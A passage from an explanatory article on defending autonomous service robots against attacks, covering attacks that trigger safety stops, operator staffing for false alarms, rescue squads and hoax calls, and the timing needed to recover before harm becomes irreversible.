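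Attackers can also exploit the response. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe attacks that trigger a robot's safety precautions so that it keeps stopping or refusing to act. Anderson and Shumailov foresaw a larger version they call stress jamming, in which an attacker fills an area with inputs that push every robot there into its cautious mode. If that mode is a full stop, the robots block the street. A mode that keeps them moving slowly or takes them out of the way causes less disruption.

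### Operators and recovery

Colledanchise would like robots to plan their own recovery, but he says planning over long periods in an uncertain and changing environment is far beyond the state of the art. A robot that can't recover has to ask a person for help.

One operator can look after many robots as long as the robots need help at different times. Suppose a company uses the 16-minute timer on 1,000 robots that each make three trips an hour. On a normal day it gets about four false alarms an hour, which one person can handle. If snow adds four minutes to every trip, the limit is only one standard deviation above the average, and the timers produce about 476 alarms an hour. If each alarm takes five minutes to handle, the company needs about 40 operators. Waymo had this sort of problem during the San Francisco power cut, when many cars sent confirmation requests at once.

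The company could remove most of these alarms by raising the limit when all its robots are running late, but thieves would then have more time before anyone noticed a missing robot. Operators could also deal first with robots that have left their expected route, since snow delays robots but doesn't move them off it. Some robots will still have to wait, so each needs a fallback that stays safe for many minutes without human help.

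For robots that need help on the spot, Colledanchise suggests a rescue squad of people or other robots, which the robot or anyone nearby could call. He warns that this invites hoax calls. A false report could also draw the squad away from a robot that really is under attack, so the company would want to check the robot's data before sending anyone.

Recovery works only while the harm is still reversible, so help has to arrive in time:

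$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{irreversible}},$$

where the terms are the time taken to notice the attack, the time taken to act on the alarm, and the time until the harm becomes permanent, all counted from the start of the attack. With the 16-minute timer and a crew that needs ten minutes to arrive, help reaches the robot 21 minutes after the theft. The crew might recover the robot if it can still report its position, but the thieves will have had plenty of time to empty it.

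Actions that nobody can undo, such as handing over medicine or pouring a chemical, need a check before the robot carries them out. A quick response can still limit losses that continue after the attack. For example, if a patient's heart medication is stolen, the alarm should also go to someone who can bring a replacement from the pharmacy before the next dose is due.
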